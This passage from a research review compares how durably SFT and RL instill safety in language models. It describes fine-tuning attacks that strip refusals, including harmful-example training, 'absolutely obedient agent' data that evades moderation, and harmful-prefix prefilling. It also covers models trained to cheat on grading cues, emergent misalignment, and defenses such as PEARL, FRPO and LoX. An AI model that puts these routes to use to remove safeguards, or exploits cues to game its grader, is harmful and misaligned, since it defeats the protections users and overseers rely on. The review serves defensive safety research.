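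GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 330 harmful requests on a five-point harm scale. The table shows how often answers got the worst rating before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Later training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
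| 10 "obedience" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (benign instructions), 1 pass | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (benign instructions), 1 pass | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The obedience examples contained nothing harmful. In some, the model introduced itself as an absolutely obedient agent, and in others it carried out innocent instructions after a cheerful opening phrase. The moderation tools the researchers tried did not flag any of the examples.

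These results refute the strong claim that RL makes safety durable. Both models had been through RLHF, yet Llama began answering half of the harmful requests after five updates on ten examples, and the attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 cents. Even if the models had learned to refuse mainly from SFT and RL only refined the result, adding RL did not make that safety last.

Whether safety learned by RL lasts longer than imitated safety is still open, because the experiment had no copy of Llama-2 that had learned safety from SFT alone. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the Llama-2-7B chat model gave harmful answers to 16.1% of the 330 requests, compared with 68.6% for the base model, so it kept roughly three quarters of its safety gain. The 16.1% isn't directly comparable with the 59% to 87% that Zhang and colleagues found in their SFT models, because they used only 1,000 safe answers, far less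 than Meta's safety training, and a different set of test requests. In their DPO experiments, Mistral lost nearly all of its safety.

Qi and colleagues also mixed safe answers into the harmful training data. With 100 of each, GPT-3.5's harmful rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. They write that they expected the resulting model to be less safe than the original, because the original had learned from RLHF and the remedy used only SFT. A simpler explanation is that the model was still learning from 100 harmful examples, and the experiment doesn't support their explanation over this one.

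Careful training settings can prevent some of the damage from benign data, though they do little against someone who wants to remove the model's safety. Llama lost more safety when fine-tuned on Alpaca with higher learning rates and smaller batches, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poorly chosen settings often cause the loss.

### Safety in the first few tokens

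*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that five updates can undo a large safety effort because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training will usually finish it. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

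The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer half the time and, having started, completes it 90% of the time, so it gives the harmful answer 45% of the time. Safety training could reduce the probability of starting to 0.001 without changing the probability of completing. The model would then comply about once in 1,100 attempts and would look almost perfectly safe. Anything that restores the probability of starting to one half, such as a few fine-tuning updates, would return the rate of harmful answers to 45%.

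Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each position in a harmful answer, and found it much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully 42.1% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

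Like SFT, RL gives a model little training in stopping a harmful answer it has already begun, but for a different reason. People don't naturally write SFT examples that begin with bomb-making instructions and then turn into a refusal. In RL, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the grader rarely gets to penalize what follows one. Later fine-tuning can then make harmful openings common.

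Imitation can fill this gap, because a trainer can write text that the model would never produce. Qi and colleagues built 256 "recovery examples", each starting with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switching to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, on these together with its own answers to benign instructions. Afterwards, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens produced a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. This small amount of SFT also made the model lose less safety in later benign fine-tuning, although training on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

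If safety depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should protect it. To test this, the researchers changed the later training so that it multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_{aligned}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly to hold each position. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes a token more likely than the aligned model did. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for everything after the fifth.

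With this protection, 100 harmful examples raised Llama's harmful rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT. Training on dialogue summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. This is good evidence that much of the safety in these models depends on the opening tokens. The protection works only if whoever runs the later training applies it, so it suits a company that sells fine-tuning more than one that releases weights.

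Preference optimization can be shallow too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that both SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave later ones close to the base model. The degree of shallowness depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

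### Rewarding good character

The most encouraging result for RL comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which defined 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote conversations to test these traits across 12 domains. In one medical case, the model being trained has to help someone come off a medication safely. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which the grader used to set the reward.

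The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary RL training mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of RL on the ordinary mix alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In a control run, they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the gains came from what the grader rewarded.

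Those results concern generalization. To test durability, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a comparison model, which this time was the model before any of this RL. The table shows how far each score fell. Higher scores are better on all five tests, including the one called "misalignment".

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL with trait data |
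|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, and their HealthBench scores fell by similar amounts. The bad behaviour spread well beyond medicine in the model without RL, an example of emergent misalignment, but spread much less in the trait-trained model. The similar HealthBench declines make it less likely that this difference arose because the trait-trained model learned less from the new data, although its smaller decline on HealthBench Professional means that remains possible.

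Jagadeesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and point out that their choice of comparison model limits what it can show. The two models differ both in the trait data and in whether they had been through a large amount of RL. Heavy RL of any kind might entrench a model's existing behaviour, including its good behaviour. They had a model trained with an equal amount of ordinary RL, which could have separated these explanations, but they didn't use it in this test.

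The study also had no SFT arm. A suitable arm would train a model to imitate the trait-trained model's answers to the same conversations until it scored as well on the same tests, much as Sheikh's clone imitated an RL-trained teacher in arithmetic. Without that comparison, the smaller falls might come from RL or just from more training on good behaviour. Raw falls are also a poor substitute for the share of the gain retained, because the model without RL had no gain from trait training to lose. Its falls measure the durability of whatever alignment it already had.

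Jagadeesh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that RL may instill beneficial traits more durably than SFT. A model can take on many personas, and they propose that a few steps of SFT may bring one out only shallowly, while RL on beneficial traits entrenches it. Their results fit this idea, but the study does not compare the two methods.

One test, which used harmful prompts, did include the model with equal RL. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. This comparison isolates the effect of the trait data, but it measures resistance to prompting, not durability.

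### Planning for later training

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* comes closer to testing safety learned from reward alone. One of its starting models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had no built-in guardrails, so most of its later safety must have come from RL. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Two automatic judges scored the answers to harmful prompts for harm, and the reward was one minus the average of their scores. A separate reward for helpful answers to the harmless prompts kept the model from refusing everything. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way.

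Fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics for a single pass eroded the safety that the models had learned through GRPO, more sharply in Mistral than in Qwen. The paper plots these losses as curves without giving percentages, so how much safety each model kept is unknown.

The researchers blame the RL objective, which considers only how well the model behaves at the end of safety training. Their alternative, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), also considers the models that later training could turn it into:

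$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in safety training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before that training, and $Q$ is any model within a KL divergence of $\rho$ from $\pi$, averaged over prompts. The trainer doesn't need to know what the later data will be, only to assume that later training moves the model a limited distance. The trainer then optimizes for high reward even from the worst model within that distance.

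Searching through every possible $Q$ would be hopeless, but the minimum has a known form. If the trainer picks a constant $\lambda$ instead of $\rho$, the quantity to maximize for each prompt, apart from the KL penalty, becomes

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

A very large $\lambda$ turns this into the average reward, which ordinary GRPO maximizes. A small $\lambda$ gives much more weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, so ordinary GRPO doesn't favor either one. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value the researchers used for safety, the first model scores 0.90 and the second only 0.45. The second model still occasionally gives a terrible answer, and a small change to its weights could make that answer common.

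FRPO and GRPO produced models with about the same safety reward at the end of safety training, and the researchers tuned both methods to leave the models about equally far from the starting model. The FRPO models then kept more of their safety when fine-tuned on mathematics and on Alpaca, and their advantage was larger in Mistral. They learned the new task just as well, with Mistral scoring 56.2% on the mathematics test after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO. So two models can learn safety by RL from the same prompts, reach similar safety scores, and still differ in how much safety they keep after fine-tuning. How far safety training moved the models can't explain this difference.

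The GRPO model had the higher safety reward early in the Alpaca training, when the models had changed little, but its lead disappeared as the KL divergence grew. Safety also fell when the later training was RL on prompts where helpfulness earned reward. The models learned to write longer answers in general, including more detailed answers to harmful requests.

One experiment measured the advantage using a mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 56.6% of a set of mathematics problems before RL and about 73% after. The researchers then used SFT to train the models to write code.

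| RL method | Before RL | At handoff | After training on code | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.6% | 73.0% | 42.3% | −87% |
| FRPO ($\lambda = 2$) | 56.6% | 73.0% | 64.5% | 48% |

The GRPO model lost its entire gain and much of its earlier ability, while the FRPO model kept about half of its gain. The table shows the best of the seven FRPO settings tried, but even the worst ended slightly above GRPO. The advantage may not be specific to RL, since the researchers suggest the same principle might extend to SFT.

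### More preference data

The amount of safety training also matters. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aligned copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 preference pairs, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. Before the mathematics training, attack success, the share of 100 harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer, was 0% or 1% for every model. Afterwards, it was 15% for the model with the most alignment data. For the model with the least, the paper's main text gives 33%, but its detailed results give 53%. The detailed results also give 32% and 36% for the two models in between.

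More data therefore helped Llama in this test, though how much is uncertain. The pattern was less regular across other models and later training sets. The table uses another set of results from the same paper, with slightly different figures for Llama on mathematics. The "Obedience" results are averages over three runs of the attack with ten obedience examples from 2023.

| Model | Preference pairs | After mathematics | After Alpaca | After obedience |
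|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 36.6% |

More pairs made Mistral less durable under mathematics training and Llama less durable under the obedience attack. The obedience results are very noisy. The three runs behind Mistral's 36.6% gave 68%, 0% and 42%. More safety data also improved durability under SFT in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit isn't specific to preference training. A comparison between SFT and RL therefore needs to give both methods a similar amount of safety data.

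Perin and colleagues then made the DPO models more durable without training them further. For each weight matrix, they took the change that alignment had made, $\Delta W$, and split it into simple components ordered by size, a standard technique called singular value decomposition. In the Llama model with the most data, the six largest components were enough to reproduce the safety of the whole change. Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX), adds more of those components:

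$$W_{LoX} = W_{base} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest components. With $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, the model moves 2.25 times as far as DPO moved it in the directions that matter most for safety. This lowered attack success from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. But it also lowered the model's helpfulness rating, measured before any later training, from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and the model answered some harmful requests with a bare "No".

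LoX makes a model's safety more durable by moving the model farther from its unaligned state. This fits the argument that safety is easier to undo when the model moved less to acquire it, which would count against RL if RL's safety updates are smaller. But Zhang and colleagues found that safety trained on natural answers lasted longer than safety trained on stock refusals, even though it required smaller changes. FRPO also improved durability over GRPO while moving the model about the same distance. The direction of the change seems to matter at least as much as its size.

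## Side-by-side comparisons of the two methods on safety

He et al. included an SFT arm, which OpenAI's study of beneficial traits lacked. They fine-tuned a model until it misbehaved, removed the misbehaviour from some copies with SFT and from others with GRPO, and then trained every copy again. They did this for two bad behaviours, whereas Sheikh's RL teacher and its clone learned arithmetic.

Removing a bad behaviour isn't quite the same as teaching a safety policy. The models behaved better before the researchers introduced the bad behaviour, so removing it may have partly restored their earlier behaviour.

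### A habit of cheating

He and colleagues taught two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. A cue in the prompt, such as a remark attributed to a professor or a fragment of grading code, named a wrong option as the answer, and the models learned to choose it. The exploit rate is the share of questions, among those a model answers correctly without a cue, on which the cue makes it switch to the wrong option. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen.

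To remove the habit, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading cues. The SFT copies imitated GPT-5 reasoning that ignored the cue and reached the right answer, so this was supervised distillation from an outside teacher. The GRPO copies wrote four answers to each question, and each answer earned +1 for the right option or −1 for the one in the cue. The researchers also tried gradient-ascent unlearning, which reverses the usual SFT update on cheating examples to make them less likely. The table's last row shows PEARL, the researchers' own variant of GRPO.

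| Method | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy with cue | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cheating model) | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after one pass of SFT | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

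SFT and GRPO worked about equally well on GPT-OSS. On Qwen, GRPO alone failed completely and lowered accuracy on questions without cues from 46.8% to 25.1%, but it worked after one pass of SFT. Gradient ascent almost eliminated cheating in Qwen, but the model then got nearly every question with a cue wrong.

SFT and GRPO left the GPT-OSS models at nearly the same level, so the later training is a fair test of durability. The researchers trained copies on the original cheating examples or, in a separate test, on 6,000 mathematics and programming solutions unrelated to cheating. The retained share below compares the exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples with the original 70.3%.

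| Method | At handoff | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Retained share | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 54% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 53% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 71% | 4.1% |

SFT and GRPO were equally durable here. The gap after 2,000 cheating examples was smaller than the variation across three runs of either method. After the reasoning examples, the retained shares were 92% for SFT and 91% for GRPO. If rewarded behaviour generally outlasted imitated behaviour, this experiment had a good chance of showing it.

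On Qwen, the SFT and PEARL models both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT benefited from examples aimed directly at the cue. GRPO alone had removed none of Qwen's cheating, so its durability can't be measured.

On Qwen, training on the reasoning examples is a poor test of whether the earlier suppression of exploits lasted. It lowered the failed GRPO model's exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, close to the final rates of the SFT model (4.5%) and the PEARL model (4.0%). Since this training could lower the rate that far without earlier suppression, the SFT and PEARL models' low final rates don't show that their suppression lasted.

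The training budgets also differed somewhat, although He et al. describe them as matched. The settings they list work out to about 94 updates for SFT and 60 for GRPO in the cheating experiment, and GRPO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high.

### A broader tendency to harm

The second behaviour was emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned.

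No specific cue triggers this behaviour, so the researchers used 500 general safety prompts to remove it. The SFT copies trained for three passes on imitating Claude Opus 4.6's answers. The GRPO copies wrote eight answers per prompt and were rewarded according to GPT-4o-mini's alignment scores. In the main comparison, the GRPO copies first had one pass of SFT on Claude's answers. All the copies then trained again on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, equal to three passes through the original set.

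| Model | At handoff | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 57% |
| GRPO after one pass of SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 88% |
| GRPO alone | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 90% |
| PEARL after one pass of SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 98% |
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% | – |

This is the strongest direct evidence that safety learned by RL can outlast imitated safety. SFT and GRPO with an SFT warm-up started at nearly the same level of safety, but SFT lost far more of it in retraining. GRPO without the warm-up did at least as well, so the durability didn't come from the warm-up. The ordering also held when the retraining used a learning rate four times lower or five times higher.

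Even the SFT model resisted the insecure code better than the original GPT-OSS, which had never been misaligned and ended at 26.5%. This may be because the treated models could already write insecure code, so they had less to learn from the second round.

However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both the training and testing of the GRPO models, and the comparison changes with other judges. The researchers had three more models grade the same kind of answers, mainly to check their method. The table shows the misalignment rate at handoff and after 18,000 insecure examples.

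| Judge | SFT | GRPO after one pass of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% → 14.8% | 3.2% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.3% → 13.3% | 1.4% → 6.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.8% → 17.1% | 0.5% → 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 12.1% → 13.3% | 2.9% → 9.5% |

Every judge rated the GRPO model safer at the end. But the rate rose by about the same number of points in both models with the two Qwen judges, and it rose more in the GRPO model with Nemotron. If each judge would have rated the original misaligned model at about 30%, as GPT-4o-mini did, the retained shares for SFT and GRPO would be 77% and 82% with the larger Qwen judge, 49% and 57% with the smaller one, and 93% and 76% with Nemotron. These grades are noisy (the larger Qwen judge put the GRPO model at 12.8% after 500 insecure examples and 4.3% after 2,000), but they suggest that a good part of GRPO's lead over SFT already existed at handoff, and that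 its durability advantage is less certain than the main results imply.

GRPO did better again on a second set of 48 questions, though with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rate rose from 4.7% to 10.4% after SFT and from 3.1% to 5.9% after GRPO with a warm-up.

The results also don't show that the reward itself caused the difference. SFT trained on Claude's text and GRPO on the model's own, so the source of the text could explain it. In a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, misalignment stayed near or below 1–2% even after 30,000 insecure examples, both for plain GRPO and for a model labelled "SFT-Self", which was presumably trained on its own safe answers. GRPO also generated far more text during training. When it generated 24 answers per prompt instead of eight, its misalignment rate after 18,000 insecure examples fell from 3.2% to 1.5%.

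Harmless training did not noticeably weaken either model's safety. After the 6,000 reasoning examples, the SFT model's misalignment rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the GRPO model's barely changed. This experiment's evidence that safety learned by RL is more durable therefore comes only from training on data that had originally caused the misalignment.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

As with refusals, a model that GRPO has mostly cured rarely begins a bad answer and gets little practice at recovering from one. He and colleagues' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), supplies that practice:

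1. Before removing the behaviour, sample many answers from the misbehaving model and keep the bad ones.
2. Cut each bad answer off at a random point.
3. Have the model in training continue from these openings, as well as answer ordinary prompts from the start.
4. Reward continuations that turn back to good behaviour, and update the model only on the text it wrote itself.

PEARL compares each continuation only with others from the same opening. Suppose all eight answers to an ordinary prompt receive a reward of 1, while two of the eight continuations of a bad opening receive 1 and the other six receive −1. The model learns nothing from the ordinary prompt, since no answer is better than another. For the bad opening, the two recoveries get a weight of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58, so the model learns how to recover from bad openings.

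Prefix-SFT is a supervised version that uses the same bad openings but follows each one with a fixed sentence of regret and then a good answer from a teacher. Comparing it with GRPO and ordinary SFT can show whether bad openings or RL matter more. The table shows the rates at handoff and after the heaviest retraining on GPT-OSS.

| Method | Starts from | Cheating | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
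| SFT | Ordinary prompts | 5.9% → 35.5% | 3.8% → 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | Bad openings | 8.4% → 35.4% | 1.6% → 12.5% |
| GRPO | Ordinary prompts | 6.6% → 36.3% | 3.2% → 6.3% |
| PEARL | Both | 2.0% → 21.8% | 1.0% → 1.7% |

GRPO and PEARL started with one pass of SFT in the misalignment column but not in the cheating column. Training on bad openings made SFT's safety only slightly more durable but GRPO's much more so. This is some evidence that learning to recover by trial and error works better than imitating someone else's recovery. But Prefix-SFT repeated the same transition sentence in every example, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that stock safety sentences are fragile. A supervised version with varied recoveries might have lasted longer.

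PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers as the GRPO runs in this table, but the extra sampling doesn't explain its whole advantage. After the heaviest retraining, GRPO with 24 answers per prompt reached 1.5% misalignment, while PEARL with the same total and no SFT beforehand reached 0.1%. Both are RL methods, so this difference, like the one between GRPO and FRPO, shows that how a developer applies RL can matter a good deal for durability.

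### When RL has nothing to reward

RL can fail to remove bad behavior in the first place, which is a separate problem from durability. In related experiments, which are still in progress, researchers taught small models to cheat nearly every time and then tried to remove the habit. They used three kinds of cue and models of 3, 4 and 20 billion parameters. SFT removed 83% of the cheating on average, with a range of 63% to 95%. GRPO and PPO, another RL algorithm, removed only 13% on average, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 98%.

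In the failed runs, every sampled answer earned the same reward, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p^n$$

A group of eight answers has a 94% probability of containing at least one right answer when the model is right 30% of the time, and a 0.8% probability when it is right once in a thousand. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of 30 groups contained an honest answer, even at a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. Chance could decide the outcome in other models. GRPO removed 82% and 77% of one kind of cheating from the Llama model in two runs, but none in a third run that differed only in its random seed.

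Something else must have contributed to GRPO's failure on Qwen in He and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on questions without cues fell by more than 20 points, so the updates clearly changed the model.

The gap between 83% and 13% measures the initial effect, so it isn't evidence that SFT's effect lasts longer. When the researchers continued with SFT on ordinary question-answering data, there was no relapse to compare, because cheating fell further, from 47% to 33% in the models that had already gone through SFT and from 70% to 35% in those that had gone through GRPO. SFT also had an easy task, since its examples corrected exactly the habit the researchers had implanted, on the same kind of questions.

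Safety training can run into the same problem if a model never refuses a certain kind of request. Deliberative alignment starts with SFT, which OpenAI describes as providing "a strong prior for safe reasoning".

### Comparisons that stop at handoff

Most side-by-side comparisons of SFT and RL end when the safety training does, so they can't measure durability.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the source of the generalization claim, didn't test safety. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king were all worth 10 during training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and was tested on relative ones such as "left". SFT and RL started from the same model and used equal amounts of computation. The table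 shows the accuracy under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse under new rules in every case. In the navigation task, the model presumably kept giving compass directions, which are always wrong in the test. RL's gains in the card game were modest and depended on feedback. The model could try again after a program checked its answer and identified the errors. With one check per problem, it improved by only 0.5 points under the new rules, compared with 6 points with ten checks. RL also failed to restore performance under new rules when the model had already been through too much SFT.

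These results don't reliably hold for safety. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to check its first answer against a safety policy and revise it. The average rate of safe answers to three jailbreak attacks was 43.9% before training, 90.2% after SFT alone and 81.6% after RL alone. On the attack with the largest gap between the two methods, SFT reached 90.5% and RL only 59.5%, while SFT followed by RL reached 97.0%. The SFT examples taught the model how to reflect on a policy, which it would have had to discover unaided with RL alone. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also found that RL without a stage of imitation left a safety gap of more than 10 percent in three model sizes.

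*Beyond SFT* reaches the opposite conclusion for reasoning models. It compares SFT on three datasets of safety reasoning, RL on the prompts from one of them (STAR-1), and contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a preference method. AttaQ scores answers to adversarial questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests. The last two columns cover scientific and mathematical reasoning.

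| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| | SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| | CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
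| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| | SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| | CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5% | 68.3% |
| | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL had the best safety scores in both models and mostly preserved reasoning, but the choice of SFT data mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. On the DeepSeek model, replacing SafeChain with STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, and replacing SFT on STAR-1 with RL raised it by another 0.02. The gap between SFT and RL was larger on AIR-Bench, 0.07 in both models. However, refusals raise the score on that test, and the comparison doesn't include harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse by mistake.

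The match between teacher and student seems to matter too. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and this text was more predictable for the student derived from DeepSeek than for Granite. Granite also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

Better data can make SFT quite effective. STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples, selected for diversity and filtered by a GPT-4o-based grader. SFT on these examples improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning ability by an average of 1.1% (*STAR-1*, 2025). *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) found that imitating DeepSeek-R1's safe answers did little for safety, but that correcting five risky patterns in the distilled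 data produced large improvements. It also found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did. This shortcut might make safety less durable, since templates resemble the repeated refusals that did badly under later fine-tuning, and a developer who checked safety only at handoff would miss any such loss.

For general reasoning, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* also attributes RL's advantage partly to data and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap.

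Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, also compared how well different methods restore safety after it has been removed. They used six fine-tuning methods to make Llama-3.1-8B unsafe and then tried the same methods to make it safe again. DPO generally restored more safety than the four SFT methods, except when LoRA or QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, had been used to make the model unsafe. DPO also reduced the model's general ability the most. Only the preference method ORPO made Gemma-2-9B unsafe, and both preference methods and two of the SFT methods then partly restored its safety. DPO had more information than SFT because it trained on the unsafe answers as well as the safe ones. The comparison does not measure how long the restored safety lasts.

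### From generalizing further to lasting longer

People who accept that RL generalizes further may argue that its effects must last longer, because a general rule seems harder to erase than memorized phrases.

Refusals that generalize better can also be easier to erase. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful request. One model refuses all of them because a single internal feature responds to anything that sounds risky. Another has memorized separate refusals for 50 kinds and complies with the rest. Both are then trained to answer harmless requests, some of which sound risky, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Those requests activate the first model's general feature, and training weakens it until the model refuses nothing. They don't activate the memorized refusals, so the second model still refuses its 50 kinds. The same mechanism protects the separate music feature in Feng and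 colleagues' theory.

Real models are presumably somewhere in between. The argument fails if one model can generalize better than another and still lose more of its safety, and the results of He and colleagues include such a case. None of the models had trained on the 48 additional questions, so the rate at handoff measures how well the removal of misalignment generalized.

| Method | At handoff | After 18,000 insecure examples |
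|---|---|---|
| Prefix-SFT | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| PEARL after one pass of SFT | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GRPO after one pass of SFT | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| SFT | 4.7% | 10.4% |

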